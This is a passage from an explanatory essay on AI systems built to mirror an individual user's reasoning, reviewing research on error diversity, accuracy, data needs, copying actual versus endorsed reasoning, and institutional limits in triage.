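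Another objection is that an AI that thinks differently can catch human mistakes. In the age-guessing task, the majority's answer was correct for 76% of the faces. Suppose a person and an AI each have that accuracy, and the person decides whether to take the AI's advice whenever they disagree.

| Where the AI makes its errors | Her accuracy if she always decides well | Her accuracy if she always decides badly |
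|---|---|---|
| On the same faces as she does | 76% | 76% |
| Only on faces she gets right | 100% | 52% |

An AI can help or harm a user only if its errors differ from hers, but then the effect can be large. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that people were less likely to accept a correction from an aid with unfamiliar errors, but those aids disagreed with them more often and improved their accuracy slightly more overall. This is a good argument for using unfamiliar reasoning in an adviser, but it applies less to a delegate that acts without the user, because nobody then compares two opinions. Keswani and colleagues accept that different reasoning sometimes helps, but they also cite evidence that combining people and AI doesn't always improve results.

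Critics also expect faithful models to be less accurate. Keswani and colleagues answer that this need not be true in principle, and point to the kidney models that predicted people's choices about as well as less faithful ones. This is fair if accuracy means matching the user's decisions. But if it means getting the diagnosis right or choosing the patient who will live longest, an AI that reasons exactly as a physician does will also make the physician's mistakes.

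The last objection is that one person may not supply enough data. The kidney models used more than 300 choices per person, collected over ten days. Keswani and colleagues suggest starting with narrow tasks and asking people to explain their reasoning, so that the AI needs fewer choices. The home-rental experiments make this plausible, because people's stated weights contained most of the information in 100 choices. This approach would be harder for rare decisions, or for people who have not yet worked out how they want to decide.

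### Copying habits or copying ideals

Keswani and colleagues want an AI to reason as a person would "given sufficient time and information", rather than copy everything she does. Suppose a physician normally counts a patient's dependants but, at the end of a long shift, checks only whether there are any. An AI that copied her actual reasoning would take the same shortcut in the same circumstances. If she thinks she should always count them, an AI that followed the reasoning she endorses would do so.

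Developers can test a model of a person's actual reasoning against her next decision. They can't observe what she would do with unlimited time, so a model of the reasoning she endorses depends on what she says about it or on how she decides in better conditions. Even so, a model of the reasoning people endorse seems closer to what they want. More than half of the survey's participants considered it essential or very desirable that an AI correct the systematic errors they themselves would be prone to.

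Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, found a similar gap between what people do and what they approve of. They searched 140,000 messages that 52 people had sent to language models for cases where someone treated the model as an authority on a personal question, such as whether to leave a job. The participants were often unaware that they used the models this way, and they were dissatisfied when they saw the analysis. An assistant that learned only from their behaviour might infer that they liked handing over such decisions.

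Someone has to decide which habits of reasoning count as errors. The user is the obvious choice when the decision at hand mainly affects her, although what the system shows her may influence her answer. If developers decide, they build their own view of good reasoning into an AI that is supposed to reflect hers. In kidney allocation or triage, other people's lives are at stake, so a hospital or an army has good reason to set limits.

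Keswani and colleagues describe work by Borders and colleagues on military medics that suggests what such limits might be. Medics were willing to delegate to colleagues who took more or less personal risk than they would, within an accepted professional range. But medics who ignored group membership in their own decisions often refused to delegate to a colleague who favoured patients from that colleague's own group. A medic who favours their own unit and sees nothing wrong with it would endorse an AI that does the same, so the army would have to rule out such an AI.
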